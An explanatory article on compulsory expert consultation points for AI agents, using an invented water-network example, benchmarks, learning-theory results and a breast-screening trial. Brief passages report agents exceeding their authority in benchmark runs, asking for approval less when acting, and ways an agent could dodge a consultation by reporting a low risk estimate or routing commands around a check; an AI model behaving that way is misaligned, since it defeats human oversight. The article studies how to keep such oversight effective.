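# Compulsory expert consultation in autonomous AI systems: when to ask, whom to ask and how to use the answers

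## What a compulsory consultation point consists of

A consultation point is a step at which an AI system may not act until it has obtained the judgment of human experts. The term applies mainly to AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and take actions such as moving money, changing software or operating machinery. An agent makes far more decisions than people could review, so its operator usually lets it make most of them alone and requires consultation on only a few. The consultation is compulsory when the agent cannot waive it. Once a decision meets a condition that people set beforehand, the software around the agent blocks the action until the experts have answered.

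A compulsory consultation point combines two older practices. The first is structured expert judgment, in which risk analysts have for decades asked panels of specialists to estimate quantities that nobody can measure in time, such as the chance of a leak from a nuclear waste store. The second is human supervision of automatic machinery, and engineers and lawyers have long argued about how it should work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that nobody can approve every action of an agent, and calls instead for "structured human decisions at defined intervention points". How closely people intervene should depend on how risky and sensitive the action is and whether anyone can undo it.

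European law already contains something close to a consultation point. Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely by their bodily features may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the annotated *Article 14* in the collection AI Act Documents, this applies from 2 December 2027. The law allows exceptions for police and border work. Under the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may "include the person operating or using the system".

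### An example: the water network

In an invented example, an AI agent runs a regional drinking-water network, setting its pumps, valves and chemical doses. The example uses the following figures.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Decisions the agent makes in a month | 10,000 |
| Decisions among these that go to experts | about 200 |
| Cost of a harmful change | $400,000 |
| Value of a good change | $10,000 |
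| Cost of one expert's answer | $200 |
| Cost of the delay from one consultation | $1,000 |
| Experts whom the agent may call on | 40 |

In one of the 200, a pump might fail in a hot week, and the agent might propose reversing the flow in a large main so that a second reservoir can supply the district. Reversed flow can lift sediment off the pipe wall and turn the water brown. The agent is not allowed to open the valves until experts have given their judgment.

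### Three arrangements that look similar

Many agents already pause and ask their user to click "approve". The user is often not an expert on the matter and wants the task finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that such requests blur the line between user and overseer, since one person has to pursue a goal and police the means. Users also tend to start approving by reflex, which researchers call approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone is little evidence of approval fatigue. But when a research vendor swapped one request for a plainly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% of them refused it. That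 rate is very low, even considering that the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user, and that Anthropic was arguing for an automated check in place of the click.

An approval request also differs from expert consultation in what it asks for. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents check with their users, separates requests for permission (may I delete this file for good?) from requests for a missing fact (which of these two files do you mean?). A panel of experts who know the subject better than the user does assesses what the proposed action would do, which is more than giving permission and different from supplying a detail the user forgot to mention.

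Monitoring from outside is easier to mistake for consultation, because the people involved may well be experts. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a required approval a gate, where nothing happens without the human contribution, and outside monitoring a switch, where the process runs by default but a human can stop or divert it. The water agent has a gate if it reverses the flow only once an expert agrees. If it reverses the flow unless an expert objects within thirty minutes, it has a switch, and an expert who is asleep has the same effect as one who agrees. Baum and Laux add that a person at a gate is part of the decision process and does not thereby oversee it. A water company with a panel therefore still needs somebody outside to watch the agent and the panel together.

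At a compulsory consultation point, the agent keeps the task. It makes a proposal, receives the answers and continues under a rule that fixes what those answers permit. In the research field of learning to defer, the machine instead hands over the whole decision when it defers. The model in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) either makes a prediction or outputs PASS, and after a PASS the human's decision becomes the system's output. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains a classifier that predicts and a "rejector" that chooses between the classifier and the expert case by case. One of the two decides each case alone, and by design neither sees the other's answer, as a comparison in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) sets out. The field remains active, with papers as recent as *Learning to Defer under Expert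 Drift* (2026).

### Six choices in every design

The trigger is the rule or measurement that determines whether a decision goes to experts. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common patterns in deployed agents: approval before every consequential action, review afterwards, and escalation when a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. A consultation point usually follows the escalation pattern. The water company could set a rule that every flow reversal in a large main goes to experts, or it could measure its hydraulic model's errors and send experts every change in a district where the model has lately been wrong.

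Somebody then has to choose the experts. The roster is all the experts the system may consult, and the panel is those it asks about a particular decision. For the reversed main, the company might want a hydraulic engineer, a water chemist and someone who knows that district's pipes. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, count listening to a single expert among the serious problems of conventional practice.

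What the experts see affects their answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing the proposed action, the agent's reasons, what will change and how to undo it. That list suits a user approving a file deletion, but showing the agent's reasons to a panel is contestable. Mitchell and colleagues point to research on anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The designer must also decide whether the experts see one another's answers.

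A pooling rule combines several experts' answers into one. Suppose two engineers think opening the valves is very unlikely to cause brown water, and a chemist thinks it probably will. Under a majority rule, the system opens the valves. Under a rule that follows the most worried expert, it keeps them shut.

Besides requiring the agent to ask, the designer has to decide how far it must obey the answer. The answer may be advice that the agent records and weighs, a veto, or an order to do something else. Even pure advice creates a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the agent must wait for it before acting. But consultation does little to restrain an agent that may disregard every answer.

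Experts may not reply in time, so the design must specify what the agent does if they don't. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives three options for when a deadline passes: notify the person again, proceed with a safe default, or abort. In a water network it can be hard to tell which default is safe, since leaving the valves alone also has consequences while the pump is down. If the default is the agent's own proposal, the agent no longer needs approval to act, and the expert can only stop it by objecting before the deadline.

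### Facts, forecasts and value judgments

"Should the agent reverse the flow?" contains three questions. The first is how much sediment lies in the main. This is a question of fact, because the answer exists now even if nobody has measured it. The second is whether the water at the taps will exceed the legal limit for cloudiness within 48 hours of the change. This is a forecast, which will prove right or wrong. The third is whether a day of brown water for some households is acceptable if it keeps the whole district supplied. This is a value judgment, which no later measurement will settle. The Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* gives the number of koalas in Australia as an example of a fact, and whether seagrass will recover after a port development as an example of a forecast.

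Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, restrict structured protocols to questions that are at least hypothetically verifiable and leave values to decision makers and the people affected. Two experts who both answer "no" to the flow reversal may agree about the risk but disagree about how much risk a town should bear, and a hydraulic engineer has no special standing to decide how much is acceptable. The company can separate these questions by asking the panel for the probability of a breach and having its managers, who answer to the public, decide beforehand what probability they will accept. The separation is never complete, because scientific judgment is itself laden with values, as Hanea and colleagues concede. They ask only that analysts keep scientific judgments and values apart as far as possible.

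They also warn against using expert judgment where data would be enough. If a crew can open a hydrant and take a sample within the hour, the agent should order the sample and save the experts' time for the forecast. The forecast can't always be checked, because if the panel's answer stops the flow reversal, nobody learns whether the water would have turned brown.

Experts should give numbers for both facts and forecasts, because an agent cannot tell what probability each expert means by a word such as "likely". In an exercise that M. G. Morgan published in 1998, reproduced in slides from the US National Academies, senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned probabilities to such words. The lowest probability that they counted as "likely" varied among them by a factor of about ten thousand, and some advisers' range for "likely" overlapped with others' range for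 "not likely".

A stated probability can be a relative frequency, as when an engineer judges that 5 in 100 flow reversals in old iron mains discolour the water. For a single event, such as one reversal in a particular main, it is a degree of belief. One way to define that degree of belief is through a bet. Someone who puts the chance of brown water at 5% should find a bet on it exactly as attractive as one on drawing a red ball from a drum that holds 5 red balls among 100. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires analysts to define the question well, choose experts with the right knowledge, settle the form of the answer, review the evidence and record the experts' reasons.

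Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an engineer has given a 20% probability on fifty occasions, the event should have happened on about ten of them. If it happened on twenty-five, the engineer's 20% means 50%, and anyone who acts on the stated number will take risks without knowing it. A single answer almost never reveals poor calibration, because an event that an expert correctly rated at 20% can still happen. Assessors therefore need a series of questions with known outcomes to score an expert.

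To be useful, a panel member has to be well calibrated and also able to distinguish dangerous changes from harmless ones. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

### Why make it compulsory, and how it can become a formality

There is fairly strong evidence that agents do badly when an operator simply tells them to consult experts whenever they are unsure. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or garbled several pieces of essential information in each of a set of programming and database tasks. With everything restored, four leading models of early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to notice the gaps and question a simulated colleague, they solved 4–24%. The tasks were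 impossible without asking, so the drop exaggerates what would happen in ordinary work, but the models had the means to ask and mostly did not use it well.

Pochampally had ten models judge whether a proposed action needed the user's approval, then carry out the same tasks with tools. All ten asked for approval less often when acting than when judging, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Three of the models were also tested on cases where a written policy determined the right decision, and their accuracy was between 97.3% and 100%. This is the best argument for a compulsory trigger, because these models followed a rule about when to ask far more reliably than they recognised the need themselves. However, the rule cases were synthetic and simple, and a water company's real triggers may be more complicated.

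Better models may weaken the argument for compulsory consultation. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone* instead proposes "Non-Delegable Junctures", stages of expert work that people keep however capable the agent becomes. It bases this more on human weaknesses than on the agent's. It argues that people who only watch for errors become less vigilant when errors are rare, so the procedure itself should preserve their authority.

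In 2012 two hospitals in Hamilton, Canada, made a specialist consultation mandatory for every inpatient with *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood, a dangerous infection. The laboratory alerted the specialist directly, and the specialist had 24 hours to complete a formal consultation. Martin, Harris and colleagues (2015) compared the years before and after the change in *Management and outcomes in patients with Staphylococcus aureus bacteremia*. Consultation rose from 73% to 83% of cases, with nearly all of the rise at the hospital where doctors had consulted least, and adherence to treatment guidelines rose from 64% to 80%. Mortality did not change, though the study was too small to detect a modest effect. Doctors had to consult the specialist but could start treatment before doing so, and some patients received no consultation, for reasons the investigators could not find.

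A later trial in Germany, however, suggests that an expert can take part without changing the outcome. *Effect of Automated Telephone Infectious Disease Consultations to Nonacademic Hospitals* reports on 386 patients with the same infection in 21 hospitals. Specialists telephoned the treating doctors without being asked, and 30-day mortality stayed the same. The investigators concluded that specialists should continue to see such patients at the bedside.

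The main worry about compulsory consultation is that the step will exist on paper but do nothing. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's institutions, describes cases of this. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were supposed to review the notices, but their targets rewarded volume and many passed them on unread. Polish job advisers could overrule an algorithm that sorted the unemployed into categories, but they had too many clients and too little training, and some of their managers forbade them to overrule it. People were present in both cases, but the Australian staff had no incentive to use their power to object, and the Polish advisers often lacked both the incentive and the power.

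According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accept 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, or people may think harder when they are asked less often and the question gives them something to disagree with.

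## Deciding which decisions must go to experts

The water company's agent makes 10,000 decisions a month, and the trigger has to pick the 200 or so that go to experts. It fails if it lets a harmful change through without a consultation, or if it fills the experts' day with harmless ones. One needless consultation does little harm, but a long run of them can lead to approval fatigue.

Designers can require a system to consult experts when the action is on a fixed list, when the system is unsure, when the calculated benefits of asking outweigh the drawbacks, when the situation is unfamiliar, or when the decision is randomly selected. Each of these triggers misses cases that another would catch, so a serious design will probably combine several.

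### Fixed lists of actions

The simplest trigger is a list of actions that always go to experts. Such lists usually cover actions that are irreversible, affect people outside the organisation or cost more than a set amount. The water company might list every flow reversal in a large main, every large change in the chlorine dose and every public notice. A list requires no probability estimates, anyone can read it, and an auditor can check afterwards whether the agent followed it.

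However, a list names actions, and the harm an action does depends on the circumstances. DelegationBench, a benchmark that Pochampally published in October 2026, illustrates the problem. Each of its 156 invented scenarios has a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action, and a model must choose to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Some scenarios vary how risky the wording sounds separately from how risky the action is, so "permanently delete" may refer to a disposable cache file, while the milder "remove" refers to somebody's thesis. A system that consulted a human only when it found an alarming word would ask about the cache file but delete the thesis without asking.

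Pochampally wrote a rule of this kind, which looks for 14 risk words and 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 69.1% of the scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so this figure overstates how well a word list would do on new ones. The benchmark also contains 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in a single feature: whether the user asked for the action, how much is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or who will see the result. The rule's decision changed in only 9 of these pairs, whereas the models' decisions moved in the expected direction in 22 to 34. A word list can therefore agree with people most of the time and still miss what makes a particular action dangerous.

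An agent can also get round a list without meaning to. Forty small pump adjustments, none of them on the list, may reverse the flow in a main just as opening the valves would. The company can partly prevent this by listing effects instead of commands, so that any plan goes to experts if the company's hydraulic model predicts that it will reverse the flow.

### The system's own uncertainty

An agent can consult experts whenever its confidence falls below a set level. The designer then doesn't have to foresee every dangerous action, and experts spend their time on cases where the agent is weak. To measure confidence, the designer can ask the model for a probability, or run it several times on the same decision and measure how often the answers differ.

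This trigger does not fire when the agent is confidently wrong, which is when the company most needs it. The level is also easy to set badly. In the water network, even if an agent is 95% sure that a change is safe, the remaining 5% represents an expected loss of $20,000, twice what a good change brings in. A model's answers also depend partly on the wording of the question. When Pochampally put the same 48 decisions to each model in five equivalent formats, how often the model chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points for the steadiest model and by 52.5 for the least steady.

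An agent can also be unsure about things that don't matter. Tang, Fan and colleagues studied this in *From Questions to Decisions* (November 2026) using Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and staffing shifts. In each task, an operator knows facts about the day that are missing from the agent's records, for example that one vehicle must be back at the depot by 10:00. The agent may question the operator before it submits a plan.

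Because these are optimisation problems, a solver can calculate what each hidden fact is worth. It looks for the plan that does least badly whether or not the fact holds, and records how much that plan can still lose:

Δ = min over plans *x* of max{loss of *x* if the fact does not hold, loss of *x* if it does}

The loss is the fraction by which a plan falls short of the best one, capped at 1, and a plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. If Δ is zero, the same plan is best either way and asking gains nothing. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best recipe once the agent knows the other facts. The true price of maltose does change the recipe. Tang and colleagues paired many of the useful facts with others of the same form whose Δ is zero, such as a return time for a different vehicle.

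Three of the four models asked questions regularly, uncovering 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of the similar-looking facts that did not. Their questions therefore favored the useful facts only slightly, and on the larger tasks this preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four, asked about 11 questions per task on most of these but still uncovered only 37% of the useful facts. When every fact was supplied at the start, 5–28% of the models' first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58–98% when the models had to ask.

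The operator, a simulation modelled on 79 sessions with human participants, answered only questions about particular objects, so the agent couldn't ask whether anything else had changed. This made the tasks harder than most real consultations, in which an engineer would volunteer more. But the restriction applied equally to the useful facts and the look-alikes, so it doesn't explain why the models barely distinguished between them. An agent that asks whenever it is unsure may therefore ask experts many questions whose answers could not change what it does.

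### Expected value

A consultation is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs its drawbacks. To turn this into a rule, let *p* be the chance that a change is harmful, *H* the loss from a harmful change and *G* the value of a good one. The panel stops a share *s* of harmful changes and refuses a share *r* of good ones, and each consultation uses resources worth *C*.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected result is

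(1 − *p*)*G* − *pH*.

If it asks and obeys the panel, only a share 1 − *r* of good changes and a share 1 − *s* of harmful ones go ahead, so the expected result is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*G* − *p*(1 − *s*)*H* − *C*.

Subtracting the first from the second shows that consultation is better than acting alone when

*psH* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*rG*.

The left side is the harm the panel prevents, and the right side is the cost of asking plus the value of the good changes the panel blocks by mistake.

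Suppose that the water company asks three experts, who together stop 80% of harmful changes and wrongly refuse 5% of good ones. Their answers cost $600 and the delay costs $1,000, so *C* is $1,600. With a harmful change at $400,000 and a good one at $10,000, the agent should consult when

320,000*p* > 1,600 + 500(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 0.66%, or roughly 1 in 150. The expected results for a single change are as follows.

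| True chance of harm | Act without asking | Consult three experts | Drop the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $9,180 | $7,721 | $0 |
| 2% | $1,800 | $6,110 | $0 |
| 5% | −$10,500 | $3,425 | $0 |
| 10% | −$31,000 | −$1,050 | $0 |

The upper limit for consulting a panel is about an 8.8% chance of harm. Above that, the agent should drop the change, because even a panel's approval wouldn't make it worth pursuing. This assumes that dropping the change has no downside, which would be wrong if a pump is about to fail.

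The threshold depends on how much a harmful change would cost and what share of harmful changes the experts would stop. If a harmful change cost $4 million, the agent should consult once the risk of harm reaches about 0.07%. If the experts stopped only 40% of harmful changes, the threshold would rise to about 1.3%, because their answers would be worth less. The company therefore needs to measure how many harmful changes its panel catches. The rule also treats each consultation separately, so it doesn't account for limits on the experts' time, which may force the company to set a higher threshold.

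The weak point of the rule is *p*. Suppose the agent puts the risk of a change at 0.2% when it is really 2%. The agent calculates that a consultation would lose $1,459, so it acts alone, when consulting would in fact have gained $4,310. A hundred such mistakes a month would cost the company $431,000 a month. The opposite mistake, putting the risk at 2% when it is 0.2%, costs only $1,459 each time. A company that doubts its agent's estimates should therefore round them up.

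Even a small doubt about its model can determine whether an agent should consult an expert. An agent may calculate a risk of 0.2% from its model of the district, but there may be a one in ten chance that the model is wrong and the risk is really 5%. The weighted average is 0.68%, just above the threshold. If the agent reports only the 0.2%, it leaves out the main reason to consult.

An agent is also likely to be more overconfident about the changes it proposes than about changes in general. If it compares fifty plans and picks the one that looks best, it will tend to pick one whose risk it has underestimated. The company can check by counting harms among the changes that went ahead, but it would need about 450 changes without harm to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.66%, and that many again for each type of change it wants to judge separately. Until then, it could use the higher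 of the agent's estimate and the historical rate for that type of change. If 5 in 100 reversals in old iron mains have discoloured the water, an agent's estimate of 0.2% should not be enough for a reversal in such a main to skip the panel.

### Unfamiliar situations

The company can also trigger consultation based on how much a situation differs from earlier ones, which does not rely on the agent's confidence. The software describes each situation by measurements such as flow, temperature, pipe material and season. It then calculates the distance to the nearest situation that experts have already judged, and sends the decision to experts if that distance is too large. This is useful because an estimate of *p* is least reliable where the agent has no track record.

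It fails when the measurements leave out what has changed. If a contractor replaced a valve last week and nobody recorded it, the district looks the same. Familiar situations can also be dangerous, as the old iron mains show. More measurements help catch hidden changes, but they also make nearly every situation look new, because each day differs from earlier days in some way.

### A random share of all decisions

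Choosing decisions at random for expert review can expose a type of harmful decision that the list, the confidence level, the calculation and the distance measure all miss, because each of those triggers depends on someone's idea of which decisions are dangerous. An agent also cannot learn to escape random selection by presenting certain decisions differently.

Random consultation provides little protection. If the company sends a random 1% of the remaining 9,800 decisions to a panel of three, it pays about $157,000 a month for 98 more consultations and stops less than 1% of the harmful changes among those 9,800. The main benefit is learning whether the company's other triggers miss harmful changes. But a panel that wrongly refuses 5% of good changes will refuse about five of the 98 even if all of them are harmless, so the company has to investigate each refusal before counting it as a miss.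 Where harm shows up quickly at the taps, monitoring outcomes is cheaper. Random consultation is more useful for slow damage such as corrosion, which may take years to appear.

### What asking for help can guarantee

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, combined random questions with questions about unfamiliar situations, and proved what an agent can achieve with them. Most machine learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from every mistake and can therefore learn by trying things. Their model drops that assumption and allows for catastrophes, which they define as any irreparable harm.

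1. At each of *T* steps, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do there.
2. Each step has a payoff, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened so far. The agent never observes this payoff, since in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.
3. The agent's result is the product of all the payoffs, which equals its chance of getting through all *T* steps without catastrophe.
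4. Its regret is the mentor's result minus its own. The agent succeeds if its regret and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero as *T* grows.

This standard is demanding because the probabilities multiply. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each decision has only about a 0.005% chance of making 10,000 decisions without one.

The agent must also be able to apply what it learns in one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the mentor's action was right in one situation, it is nearly as good in a similar one. Any extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

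Their first result is that, in the worst case, any algorithm whose share of questions falls to zero has a regret that approaches 1. In general, an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and makes the right action in each independent of the right action in the others, so the agent learns nothing about one section by asking about another. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them and is wrong a fixed share of the time. Local generalization keeps the extra risk from each wrong guess small, but over enough steps these risks add up until catastrophe is nearly certain.

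The positive result applies when the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of policies that a machine could learn in an ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal. A finite VC dimension (the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of answers) is enough if the situations arrive with enough randomness that no adversary can choose them exactly. A finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement, is enough even if an adversary chooses every situation.

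Under either condition, the agent can keep a weighted set of candidate policies, each a guess about how the mentor behaves. On randomly chosen steps it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have answered differently. On the other steps it draws a policy at random according to the weights. It takes the action that policy proposes if its stored answers include a sufficiently similar situation in which the mentor took that action, and otherwise it asks. The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the harm from each mistake. Regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks then both approach zero.

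This model rewards the agent only for avoiding catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents that must also do useful work. In the extended model, the agent's actions determine which situations it meets later, including some it can never leave. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, and nobody resets it. They proved that its average reward per step can still approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. The key step shows that the shortfall in total reward over *T* steps is at most *T* + 1 times the total shortfall in safety, so if the safety shortfall goes to zero, the average shortfall in reward does too.

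These guarantees are far from usable in a system like a water network. In the extended result, the bound on the number of questions grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of decisions and *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for ten measurements is about 66% of decisions in a run of 10,000 and 53% in a run of a million. The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues say it is not ready for practical use.

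The larger gap is that both papers compare the agent with the mentor, so an agent that matches a poor mentor satisfies the theorem and still causes catastrophes. A mentor who is 99.99% safe at each decision has only a 37% chance of making 10,000 decisions safely. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no almost perfectly safe mentor exists. They also assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy and answers every question immediately, whereas real experts disagree, get tired, change their minds and depend on what the agent shows them. The water company's panel lets a fifth of harmful changes through. The theorems give a good reason to ask experts in unfamiliar situations and at random, but they don't show that the answers are reliable.

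### Whether the model or separate code fires the trigger

In the theorems, the agent asks whenever the algorithm tells it to, but a language model may not. The ten models in DelegationBench asked less often when acting than when judging proposed actions, even though they could always question the user in the 48 scenarios that Pochampally turned into tasks with simulated tools. If someone choosing a trigger shows a model proposed actions and records its answers, the results will therefore probably overstate how often it would consult anyone in operation.

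Letting a model decide when to consult has a deeper weakness, because one error can cause both a bad action and the failure to ask about it. If the agent misreads the hydraulic data and classifies the main as clean, it will propose the reversal without consulting anyone. This can happen without an attacker. Pochampally cites another benchmark, AuthorizationBench, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5–26.6% of runs, more often under ordinary work pressure than when given planted malicious instructions.

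Separate code avoids the shared error if it works from its own information. For example, it can intercept the command to open the valves, look up the main's diameter and age, and hold the command until the panel has answered. It does not help much if the model supplies *p* and the code only compares it with 0.66%, because the model can still avoid a consultation by reporting a low enough *p*.

Code can also miss cases that need consultation, because the purpose of a command isn't always clear from the command itself, and an agent that can write programs may reach the same valve by a route that the code doesn't monitor. The best place for the check is therefore the last point before the physical change, which here is the valve controller. The controller should refuse any listed command that arrives without a record of the panel's approval. The model can still serve as an extra trigger, since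 it may detect a danger that no rule describes. It should be able to add consultations but not to cancel them or to edit the measurements that the code reads.

### A trigger tested on more than 100,000 women

The best large-scale evidence about a trigger comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, 105,934 women received either this double reading or screening in which an AI risk score from 1 to 10 helped decide how many radiologists read each examination. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The investigators fixed this rule in advance in the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021).

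Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the workload and the cancers that screening found.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

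The radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. A single reader could still have missed dangerous cancers that a second would have caught, so the trial's main measure was the number of cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be chance, but the data ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the investigators had set. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received the all-clear.

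This is strong evidence that a score can concentrate expert attention without making the outcome worse. It is weaker evidence for the trigger alone, because the software also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 to 10, and the radiologists could see the scores. That help may explain some or all of the extra cancers detected. Hernström and colleagues suggest that knowing the score made radiologists more alert to high-risk images and less prone to false alarms on low-risk ones.

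The software's makers had calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations in each score group, but only 7.2% of those in the trial scored 10. A threshold set on one population can refer a larger or smaller share of cases to experts in another, and a water company whose trigger referred more decisions than planned would quickly run out of experts. The software also failed to analyse 342 examinations, which went to standard double reading, so the women got more human attention when the trigger failed.

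The radiologists were told to recall every woman in the group with the very highest scores, about 1.2% of examinations, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they did not simply follow the score either. Every examination in the trial went to at least one radiologist, however low its score. The Swedish results therefore can't show how safe the water company's trigger is, because it chooses between three experts and none, while the trial's trigger chose between one and two.

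## Choosing experts by measured performance

Once a trigger fires, the water company has to choose a panel of three from its roster of 40. It can go by credentials such as degrees and years of service, ask the experts which colleagues they rate highly, or test the experts and choose those who do well. Testing takes the most work, but there is fairly strong evidence that credentials and reputation are poor ways to find the best judges.

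### Credentials and reputation

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The participants rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer test questions in their field. They then estimated five to ten quantities whose true values the organisers knew, discussed their estimates and answered again. The ratings rose with years of experience (correlations between 0.49 and 0.84). Their self-ratings also agreed closely with their peers' ratings of them, even in workshops where most participants were strangers who had introduced themselves for about a minute.

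The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Their correlation with the size of a person's errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it. A negative correlation means that higher-rated people made smaller errors. None was statistically significant, but with only 13 to 25 people in a workshop, the tests could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Most of the correlations were negative, and the average was about −0.2 in both rounds, so reputation may help predict accuracy, but it would explain only 3 or 4% of the variation.

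In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to forecast measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of coral-eating starfish. Experience, self-rating and academic title did not predict accuracy, and peers had not recommended the most accurate participants. Participants nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts. Among those who took part, the men's 80% intervals contained the true value 61% of the time and the women's 81%, though the women's intervals were somewhat wider. Nomination therefore did not favour the better-calibrated group, although more men may have been nominated because the field employs more men.

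Knowledge of the subject still matters. Burgman and colleagues note that experts usually outperform lay people within their field, and that experience improves judgment where feedback is quick and clear, as in weather forecasting. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) found in *Expert Predictions and Errors in Research Funding Decisions* that reviewers' ratings of research proposals predicted the outcomes only when the reviewer knew the field well, though reviewers also favoured their own field. The company can therefore use credentials to decide who joins the roster, leave out anyone with a stake in the answer, and use measured performance to choose among the rest.

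### Calibration questions

A calibration question comes from the expert's own field. The expert doesn't know the answer, but the assessor knows it or will soon learn it. Such questions are the basis of the Classical Model, a method of structured expert judgment that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed from the late 1980s. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An engineer asked for the peak cloudiness of the tap water during next Tuesday's routine flushing might answer 0.4, 1 and 3 units. The engineer is then estimating a 5% chance that the peak will be below 0.4, a 50% chance that it will be below 1, and a 5% chance that it will be above 3.

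*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) prefers to test experts on forecasts from exactly the field in question that can be checked shortly after the test. Unpublished past measurements from that field and forecasts from a neighbouring field are reasonable substitutes. Past measurements from a neighbouring field are a last resort. The test questions should make the expert weigh several uncertainties, as a real consultation does, instead of testing memory, and should have the same format as the real questions. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which the experts who estimated single quantities well tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

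Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions for each expert, while Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 in a workshop that lasts a day or more. One or two specialists should help write the questions, and they can't then take the test.

### The statistical-accuracy score

Each true value falls into one of four intervals: below the expert's 5th percentile, between the 5th and the 50th, between the 50th and the 95th, or above the 95th. If the expert's percentiles are right, the shares in the long run are *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The assessor counts the observed shares *s* over *N* questions and calculates

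2*N* · *I*(*s*, *p*) = 2*N* · Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*),

where the sum runs over the four intervals. *I* is the relative information of *s* with respect to *p*. It is zero when the two match and grows as they move apart.

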